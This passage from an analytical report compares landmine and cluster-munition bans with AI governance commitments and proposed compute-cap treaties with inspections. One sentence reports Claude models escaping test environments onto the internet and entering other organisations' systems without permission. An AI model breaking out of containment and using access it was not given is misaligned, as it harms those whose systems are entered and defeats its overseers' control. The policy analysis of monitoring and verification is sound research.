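Casualty figures are a less reliable measure because they depend heavily on which wars are going on and who is fighting them. They also include people killed or injured by other leftover explosives. Recorded casualties fell to about 3,300 in 2013 but reached 6,929 in 2025, the most since 2020. In 2024, improvised mines, which are used mostly by rebels and other armed groups, caused more casualties than factory-made ones.

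### Countries that never joined

Campaigners hoped that the bans would make the weapons shameful even for governments that had not signed. Their best evidence for this is the trade in mines. Nine non-members, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, formally stopped exporting antipersonnel mines. The Monitor published its first report in 1999, and by late 2024 it had not conclusively documented any transfer between governments. It may have missed some trade. Mine-clearers in Afghanistan found many hundreds of Iranian mines stamped 1999 and 2000, although Iran said it had stopped exporting in 1997. Exporters also gave up little, because most of their potential customers had joined the ban.

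The Monitor estimated that non-members held about 160 million antipersonnel mines in 1999 and may now hold fewer than 50 million, but nearly all of the difference comes from a revised estimate for China. The Monitor had put China's stockpile at 110 million until 2014, when the Chinese government said it had fewer than five million. Nobody knows how China counted, and the revision doesn't show that it destroyed any mines.

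The United Nations votes every year on a resolution supporting the Mine Ban Treaty. The number of countries in favour rose from 142 in 1997 to 173 in 2024. Over the same period, 13 non-members, among them the United States, Russia, India and Pakistan, never voted for the resolution. Several of them say they share the treaty's humanitarian aims but need mines for their security. More than a dozen other countries voted for the resolution before joining the treaty, so the vote may have been a step towards membership for some.

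None of these counts can separate shame from lack of need, the same problem that limits statistical studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The United States last used antipersonnel mines on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War. It stopped exporting them in 1992 and producing them in 1997, and according to a brief by Amnesty International USA, it used only one such munition, in 2002, over the following decades. This is impressive restraint for a country with about three million mines in storage. But the treaty cannot have caused the end of exports, which came five years before it existed. American forces also spent much of the period patrolling Iraq and Afghanistan, where minefields would have hindered them.

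US policy later changed with almost every president. In 2014 the Obama administration ruled out using or buying antipersonnel mines except for the defence of South Korea. The Trump administration dropped that limit in January 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. The second Trump administration dropped it again with a memo of 2 December 2025 that called mines a "force multiplier" and ordered a new policy without geographic limits, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. The stigma evidently mattered to some administrations and very little to others. A binding treaty is harder to reverse than a policy, since leaving takes formal notice and usually a vote in parliament.

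The 2020 reversal left some restrictions in place. The Department of Defense called mines "a vital tool in conventional warfare" but promised to use only types that destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. The promise may have been partly a response to the stigma, though self-deactivating mines are also more convenient for an army that expects to advance. In March 2026 American forces may have scattered anti-vehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes the Monitor's latest report on the evidence, which comes from photographs and videos that independent researchers geolocated.

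Other non-members have hardly held back. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the Monitor began. Russia has used at least 13 types in Ukraine since February 2022. Even in Russia, the ban has affected how people talk about the weapon. In 2015, the designers of one new Russian mine claimed that its sensor could tell soldiers from civilians by their footsteps.

The cluster munitions convention has had less influence on states that have not joined. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used the weapons between mid-2025 and mid-2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026). Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them, but in September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to produce them for the United States, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from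 cluster munitions* (2026).

### The war in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions throughout the war, and neither belongs to the convention. The United States began sending its own to Ukraine in July 2023, when Ukraine was short of ordinary artillery shells. Britain, Canada and other members restated their opposition to the weapon but kept supporting Ukraine. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions from Turkey. A Bulgarian company would help deliver them, although Bulgaria belongs to the convention, which forbids members to assist such transfers.

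Mines are a more serious matter for Ukraine, because it is bound by the Mine Ban Treaty. It had already missed its 2010 deadline for destroying a large Soviet stockpile, and it still declares about 3.4 million of those mines. In November and December 2024 the United States announced that it was sending Ukraine antipersonnel mines, the first such transfers between governments that the Monitor had conclusively documented. At least 29 countries and the European Union expressed concern.

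On 18 July 2025 Ukraine notified the United Nations that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty for the rest of the war. Its lawyers argued that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, because Ukraine had relied on Russia's 1994 promise not to attack when it signed the treaty. Campaigners replied that the treaty applies "under any circumstances", allows no exceptions and was written for wartime in particular. The campaigners have the stronger legal argument. Ukraine nevertheless acquired, produced and used antipersonnel mines, which Human Rights Watch counts as a violation.

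Ukraine has faced few consequences for the breach. Several governments filed formal objections, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). But Ukraine received 28 percent of the world's funding for mine clearance and related work in 2025, more than any other country. Donors had good reason not to cut this aid, since that would have hurt Ukrainian civilians, and few governments wanted to punish the victim of an invasion. The same sympathy would protect almost any state that broke the rule in self-defense.

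### Five governments leave

Lithuania was the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. On 18 March 2025, less than two weeks after its exit took effect, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended also leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, which no country had ever left. Finland followed on 1 April.

| Country | Treaty | Gave notice | Exit took effect |
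|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Mines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The four ministers said that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister said his country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for a changed situation. According to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*, Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a Polish lawmaker who helps lead the parliamentary defence committee, argued that in a war there would be mines on Polish soil anyway, and the only question was whether they would all be Russian. She also said that Ukraine had slowed the invasion in 2022 with almost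 three million antipersonnel mines. That is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's own reports, which have declared the same stockpile since 2020, although Ukraine says it cannot take a proper inventory until the war ends.

Military leaders in these countries had been less convinced of the need to leave the treaty. In January 2024 the head of Latvia's armed forces said that more modern weapons could do the same job and that mines worked poorly against armoured units. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee that December that the country did not need to leave the treaty to defend itself. Finland's military had reached a similar view in 2022. The governments may have learned something from the later fighting in Ukraine, or they may also have been trying to reassure voters and send Russia a message.

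If the commanders were right, the withdrawals are stronger evidence than they first seem that reputation does little to constrain states. A government that leaves a treaty for a weapon it badly needs shows only that reputation has limits, which Guzman's theory already allows for. These governments left for a weapon their own generals had called unnecessary, so they must have expected to lose little standing.

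They were right to expect that. The UN Secretary-General, at least 22 member states and 101 Nobel laureates protested, and more than 80,000 people signed a petition. Forty-seven countries had condemned Lithuania's earlier exit, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. But the International Campaign to Ban Landmines itself called the public reaction "relatively muted", and NATO allies kept reinforcing the countries that had left. The five governments had also given the required six months' notice, so their departure gave little reason to doubt their word on other matters.

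The Mine Ban Treaty's withdrawal clause may have encouraged the governments that left to do so early. If a country is at war when its six months' notice runs out, the withdrawal takes effect only when the war ends. The negotiators wanted to stop governments from dropping the ban when it mattered most, but the clause also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

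The effects on stockpiles will be large. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines, starting in 2026, and has discussed exporting some to allies. By the Monitor's estimates, only Russia has more. Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, about as many as it destroyed after joining the treaty.

Concern for its reputation led Finland to give up its mines in peacetime, when Russia seemed less dangerous and Finland's European partners expected it to join the mine ban, but did not keep it in the treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine. Of the six NATO members that have a land border with Russia, all but Norway have now left. Norway had hosted the final talks on the mine ban and led the campaign against cluster munitions, so leaving would probably have hurt its reputation more than it hurt the others'. Four of the five that left had never joined the cluster munitions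 convention.

Simone Wisotzki, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, warned that in a crisis other members might follow the five. None had by late November 2026. Lebanon joined the Mine Ban Treaty that year during a conflict, after decades of clearing mines from its south.

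## Existing AI commitments among states and companies

The treaties banning mines and cluster munitions have no inspectors, but they are binding and forbid specific weapons. As of December 2026, no international agreement limits how capable an AI system anyone may build. Governments and companies have made promises about testing, disclosure and human rights, nearly all of them voluntary.

### From Bletchley to Paris

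In November 2023 Britain invited governments and AI companies to a summit at Bletchley Park. The governments agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic harm, and promised to cooperate in studying the risks. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 29 signatories, including the United States and China. A declaration from a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, had only 11 signatories, mostly Western. Neither declaration obliges a government to do anything that others could check.

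Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China, made more specific promises in Seoul. They said they would publish safety frameworks describing the risks they would consider intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The second promise comes closest of any of these commitments to limiting development, but each company decides which risks are intolerable.

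The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, turned mostly to investment. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence institute RUSI, the organisers cut out the discussion of risk rather than just playing it down. People who wanted to present work on security threats or company safety frameworks had to use hotels around the city. The summit's declaration had more signatories than either of its predecessors, but the United States and Britain did not sign, and CSIS found few concrete actions in it. Downs and colleagues would have expected the large number of signatories, since a text that requires little is easy to sign.

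*Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, compares the Bletchley and Seoul declarations to treaties that governments sign but never ratify. Signing is an easy way to signal to foreign audiences, while ratifying requires support at home. The team used Uppsala University's database of 128 arms agreements to study the gap between signing and ratification. Neither the strictness of a treaty's verification nor its procedures for handling disputes made a significant difference, so they suspect domestic politics. Their measure covers only states that signed, so it would miss any government that strict inspections deterred from signing.

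### The Council of Europe convention

The first binding international treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. It adopted the treaty in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. China did not help draft the treaty.

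Members must make sure that AI systems used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have more freedom in how they deal with other private companies. The treaty does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to work that protects national security. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council members. Members then report to one another on what they have done, but the treaty provides for no inspectors or penalties.

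The convention has more legal force than any other AI agreement, but it covers almost none of what advocates of AI arms control worry about, and a government could comply with it fully while racing to build superintelligence.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

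1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
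4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord has no penalties and, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes, does not settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and wants the companies to police themselves.

On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to have its internal team and outside auditor in place by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they have common standards to apply. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027.

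Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law sets the accounting standards, requires listed companies to publish the results and punishes false statements. Under the accord, auditors report to the board, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditors' findings. This seriously weakens any hope that reputation will enforce the accord, because outsiders cannot think less of a company for a failure they never hear about.

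The government may eventually ask for more. Trump has set up a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and given it 120 days to report. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says that, according to media reports, the task force's charter raises the question of whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards.

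### The Paris Call and the United Nations

On 9 November 2026, France brought governments and companies together in one document, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with ten companies listed in Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are the largest of these companies, and most of the others are smaller firms such as Mistral AI and Cohere. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Britain was not among the first signers either, though its leader and the American Treasury secretary attended the meeting.

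The promises are fuller than those in the White House accord. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers agreed to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, to let qualified outside experts evaluate the models, and to have a way to shut them down. Governments plan to give whistleblowers confidential channels and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard form in one public repository. The Landmine Monitor depends mostly on public information, and a similar group for AI would need something like this repository to compare companies.

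The Paris Call has no deadlines or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents but that voluntary standards without regulators had failed before (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

By 23 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He also argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to get access to markets. The trade limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention worked similarly and gave the American chemical industry a reason to support ratification. But a company can respond by leaving the market. Andersson Sundén and colleagues mention that Meta has withheld a model from the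 European Union, and that dozens of firms asked Brussels in 2025 to delay its AI law.

Macron was speaking by video to a summit in Barbados, where the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes him as wanting "independent and credible oversight". Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press for it. The UN already has a yearly forum on AI governance and a panel of 40 scientific experts, which can inform governments but cannot carry out inspections. It launched the forum and invited candidates for the panel in September 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*.

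In September, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, proposed exploring an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when AI passes agreed levels of capability. In *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, Karadeglija (2026) reports that on the same day Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

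| Commitment | Membership | Scope | Monitoring | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Strong: 29 signatories, with the US and China | Weak: general aims | None | None |
| Seoul declaration, 2024 | Weak: 11 signatories, mostly Western | Weak: general aims | None | None |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Fair: 16 companies at first, one of them Chinese | Fair: limits that each company sets | Weak: companies' own publications | None |
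| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Fair: open to non-European states, but without China | Weak on dangerous capabilities, fair on human rights | Weak: members' own reports | Weak: legal duty without penalties |
| White House accord, 2026 | Fair: six leading American companies | Fair: controls on the most advanced models | Fair if the auditors are independent, but private | None |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Weak: some leading companies, without the US or China | Fair: testing, disclosure and shutdown | Weak so far: a public repository is planned | None, unless governments restrict market access |
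| UN Secretary-General's call, 2026 | Open to every member state | Undecided | Requested | Undecided |

### How companies kept their 2023 promises

The White House accord and the Paris Call are too new to judge by results, but an earlier set of promises gives some idea of what to expect. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments.

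They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, using the wording of the original text. One indicator is whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. A company scored one point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

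The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, or four of 30 indicators. Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least 15 months before it. But Apple was also the only company with image or audio models to score zero on the commitment to mark AI-generated content.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy of the model. Eleven companies scored zero, and none scored above two thirds. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only the lower figure is possible given those scores.

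The highest average score, 92 percent, was for marking AI-generated images and sound. Half the companies received full credit on this commitment because they made no models that produce either. The overall average falls below 50 percent if this commitment is excluded.

The 53 percent score is based on public evidence, so it does not mean that companies broke 47 percent of their promises. Companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and they have good reason to keep their security arrangements private. Actual compliance was probably higher in some areas. But Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

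The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Every company published its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that followed averaged 45 percent. The researchers suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing practices better, which may be another selection effect. They recommend that companies report, six months after signing, what they have done and which of those actions they would not have taken otherwise. If the companies in the White House accord did this, outsiders could begin to judge the accord's effect as well as the companies' compliance.

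### Does leading in AI bring prestige or disgrace?

Reputation can restrain the AI industry only if companies and governments lose standing by pressing ahead. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) doubts that they do. Dasdan describes AI development as a coordination failure, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each participant does better by continuing, whatever the others do. The paper compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical arms control on eight dimensions, including reputational cost, and finds AI the harder case on all of them.

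The argument about reputation is that a state breaking an agreement to hold back on AI would gain prestige in addition to its other gains, and might never face the disgrace that is supposed to deter it. A government that gasses civilians becomes an outcast, and even possessing chemical weapons is now shameful, but a government whose companies lead in AI attracts investment and admiration.

Dasdan's main evidence is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on governing such weapons. This is a poor test, because no agreement limited the drones and Ukraine was fighting for survival, a situation in which Guzman's theory already predicts that reputation will count for little. The war is therefore weak evidence of what governments at peace will do.

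Politicians' words and actions in 2026 support Dasdan better, because the American, French and Canadian governments do not seem to think that being ahead in AI would embarrass them. At the signing of the White House accord, Trump said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. In June, Macron promised more money for French AI in case international cooperation failed. Canada signed the Paris Call shortly after announcing a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, one of the companies that also signed it.

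But accidents do embarrass the companies. Before the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. The promise to prevent models from hacking followed these disclosures, and the 20 countries at the UN cited similar incidents when they asked for stronger oversight. Trump still resists new AI rules, but he evidently felt he had to be seen doing something.

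Public opinion has had some effect too. After opposition to new data centres in Canada and the United States, Canada's AI minister announced a voluntary agreement in which leading companies promised to limit noise and pollution and to work with communities on water and electricity. Data centres are an easier subject for public pressure than the safety of an unreleased model because people living nearby can hear them.

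The industry is divided over how fast to develop AI. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that leading figures connected with Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. Those calling for a slowdown probably expect some people to take them seriously, but a company gives up much less by asking everyone to slow down than by slowing down alone.

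Government orders have worked faster than any of these commitments. In June the Trump administration used its legal power to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took them offline on 12 June to comply, though it thought the government's security concern did not justify the step, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026).

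A country can gain prestige for leading in a technology and still be blamed for accidents. In aviation, countries are proud of their aircraft industries and still ground unsafe planes. If AI develops in the same way, reputation may help to enforce rules about testing and reporting. It would be much less useful for enforcing a limit on model capabilities, because a state that exceeded the limit without an accident might be admired for it.

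### Rules for military AI among willing states

Another proposal, in Wan, Tefera and colleagues' *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, would leave the great powers aside at first. It is modeled on the Oslo process, which produced the ban on cluster munitions. Governments already discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but the countries building the weapons can block an agreement there. A willing group of governments could instead set its own goal and deadline and decide by vote.

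Wan and colleagues begin with a Tomahawk missile that hit an elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead, most of them children. According to a Military Times investigation that Wan and colleagues cite, the likely cause was Maven, an AI-supported targeting system that had used old data listing the school as a military site.

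They also use the Uppsala database and find that nearly 40 percent of the agreements have no oversight. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. Wan and colleagues fear that military AI, like biological weapons, will end up with a treaty that nobody checks, because armies can run the AI on civilian hardware and convert a logistics model to choose targets.

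Wan and colleagues concede that their treaty would not at first bind the largest military powers, the countries that matter most. They expect its standards to spread, and say that the cluster munitions ban has damaged the reputations of governments that use the weapon. The record gives this limited support, since Russia, Ukraine, Iran and others have kept using cluster munitions and Lithuania has left the convention.

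Military AI would also be harder to monitor. Unexploded bomblets lie on the ground, where anyone can photograph them, but a missile crater doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the target. Even in Minab, it took an investigation to reach a probable answer. Wan and colleagues conclude from their history that the most durable verification developed between adversaries who feared being cheated. A coalition of like-minded states, however, would have little reason to fear cheating by its own members.

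A treaty without the great powers could still change what its members do, as the earlier bans did in Britain and Finland, but much would depend on who joined. Turkey, which signed the September statement on advanced AI models, is a major exporter of armed drones, so a Turkish promise to give up autonomous weapons would be a real sacrifice. The same promise from a country that has no such weapons and no plans for them would change very little.

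Members could also forbid their companies to supply software and parts to countries outside the treaty, which would make the weapons more expensive for all outsiders, even those that reject the norm. But a Bulgarian company is due to help deliver American cluster munitions to Ukraine even though Bulgaria has banned them, so members might not apply such a rule strictly when an ally needs the weapons.

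## Proposed AI agreements with inspections

The AI commitments made so far give no government the right to check on another, but several researchers have designed agreements that would. Most of these agreements would limit the computing power developers may use to train a model and let foreign inspectors verify that developers stay within the limit.

### What inspectors could see

Very few companies can make the specialised chips that developers use to train leading models. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors in these chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of a machine TSMC depends on, and two or three firms make most of the memory. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore think that inspectors could follow nearly all new chips from the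 factory to the data centre. China complicates this because it is building its own supply chain.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, measure clusters of chips by comparison with the H100, a widely used Nvidia model. They judge that the difficulty depends mostly on size:

| Size of cluster, in H100 equivalents | Could another government find it? |
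|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, from the building and its power use, and often from public reports |
| 10,000 | Probably, with its intelligence services |
| 1,000 | Unclear |
| Fewer than 100 | With great difficulty |

After finding a data centre, inspectors would still need to determine whether its chips are training a new model or only running an existing one, which engineers call inference. They could measure power, heat and network traffic, and install cameras. They could also have the operator declare each job, then rerun some to see whether the results match. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a treaty could require slow cables in data centres meant only for inference.

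Some chips may eventually be able to report on their own use, which would reduce the need for visits. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions secure enough to resist secret tampering by a government.

Models are much harder to track than chips. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them onto ordinary storage and run the copy on far less hardware than training the model required. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ operations each. They had published the weights of many of these models, and no treaty could recall the copies.

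Inspectors would also struggle to detect better algorithms. On past trends, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²² in three years, so a much smaller cluster would be enough. Progress can also come suddenly, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself. A few researchers with ordinary computers could make such a discovery without using enough electricity for anyone to notice.

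Developers could also disperse their training across many small clusters. This is slow and inefficient at present, but research could make it easier.

### A draft treaty that caps training

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 is among the most detailed proposals. It would turn the halt on superintelligence that MIRI wants into a binding treaty, which might last for decades. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform.

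| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approved methods, and with written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

The treaty's staff could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The cap is strict enough that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would already exceed it. Scher and colleagues set the limit that low partly because better algorithms will make models of any given size more capable by the time a treaty takes effect.

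Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) into declared facilities. This threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half speed would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored cluster would be of little use for cheating. But a hundred such clusters could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if they worked together without losing efficiency. The draft therefore treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster and restricts research into dispersed training.

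The proposed agreement also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues admit that they dislike this restriction, but think a limit on hardware would otherwise fail within a few years. To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. The number of people involved may be manageable, since the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Members would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. These measures are plausible for large projects, but a small group working on an unusual approach could easily evade them.

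A council made up at first of the United States and China would run the agreement. Any member could request a surprise inspection, and if the council approved, the suspect would have to open the site within 24 hours. Because all council decisions would require consensus, the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes against it. Scher and colleagues expect Washington and Beijing to receive all the data that inspectors collect and to rely on their own intelligence services as well, which would help, although those services cannot demand entry to a building.

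The draft is much tougher on countries outside the agreement. Members could not sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment, except in rare cases. Outsiders could rent computing power in member countries, under the same monitoring as everyone else. If there were credible evidence that any country was trying to build superintelligence, a member could respond with sabotage, seizure of chips or, as a last resort, military strikes, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The member would not need the council's permission to act, but the council would review the action afterwards.

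A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues say this goes further than the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. They concede that effective barriers to leaving are difficult to create, and give the example of North Korea, which sanctions did not stop after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and China seem very unlikely to obey the rule, because a government that left to build superintelligence would want to keep its chips, and the other members could take them only by force.

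Partial membership is therefore acceptable in this design only if the strongest members are willing to coerce everyone else. The draft gives countries a reason to join by letting members keep using and making AI chips. But it depends very little on loss of standing and heavily on agreement between two rival governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither was concerned enough in 2025 to accept the draft. They suggest starting with hotlines, information exchanges and advance notice of large training runs.

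### If reputation were the main penalty

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a similar cap on training that its signatories, the NATO countries and China, cannot enforce by switching off each other's chips. Material penalties in this scenario are minor, so "the main reason to comply is the reputational cost of a violation". This is close to the version of the argument that needs the least enforcement.

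Finke assumes that reputation would matter but does not try to show that it would be enough. Reputation is worth more if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, and Finke is unsure that they will. A country that expects AI to do most of its work at home has less reason to care what its trading partners think. Guzman's theory gives another reason for doubt, since reputation has the least effect when the gain from a violation is very large.

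Finke's main subject is how such an agreement should end. None of the treaties Finke surveyed, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and START, set out the conditions under which they would no longer be needed. They mostly say how a dissatisfied member may leave. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when it was safe to raise the limit. Countries are more likely to sign, and less likely to cheat, if they can see a legitimate way out.

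Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke based this on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If an outsider started to catch up, members would need to be free to respond before it finished building. The draft treaty's 12-month notice period instead gives the remaining members time to deal with the one that is leaving, and no single period can serve both purposes well.

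### How long a monitored pause could hold

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) considers two countries that agree to pause and monitor each other. Gan asks how long each would have to respond if the other secretly resumed work, and how that time would change during the pause.

Gan's model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need about 12 months to catch up, twice the length of the lead. This is because much of its progress comes from copying the leader's methods, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. Let u be the ratio of progress from copying to progress from the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. In a simplified version, in which the follower's own research goes at a steady pace, the catch-up time divided by the lead is

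(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

When u is 3.9, the result is about 2, and copying accounts for about 80 percent of the follower's progress. The full model, in which research speeds up over time, gives 81 percent.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same. But Gan assumes that they go on installing chips for other uses, and that their total computing power doubles every six months. In the model, doubling the pace of research takes four times as many chips. After 24 months, a follower that started to cheat would have 16 times as many chips as at the start and could do its own research four times as fast. It would catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12.

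Next, Gan assigns each outcome a value for each country:

- Both pause: 2.5
- Both race: 1.0
- One advances in secret and nobody responds in time: 3.2 for the cheater
- A rival advances while the country keeps waiting: 0.6

With these payoffs, a country that cheats without being caught in time gets 3.2 instead of 2.5, a gain of 0.7. If the other country finds out in time, it resumes its own programme, and the cheater ends up in a race worth 1.0, or 2.2 less than successful cheating. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent.

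But monitoring has to detect cheating before the follower catches up. If evidence turns up at random, at an average of m findings a month, the chance of at least one finding in w months is 1 − e^(−m × w). For this to reach 32 percent, m × w must be 0.383. With 12 months to respond, monitoring that produces one finding every 31 months on average is enough. With 5.74 months, it would have to produce one every 15 months, which costs about twice as much.

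Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 × m for each country. A country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so it will not accept a monitoring cost above 1.5.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost | Better than a race, at 1.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 | Yes |
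| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
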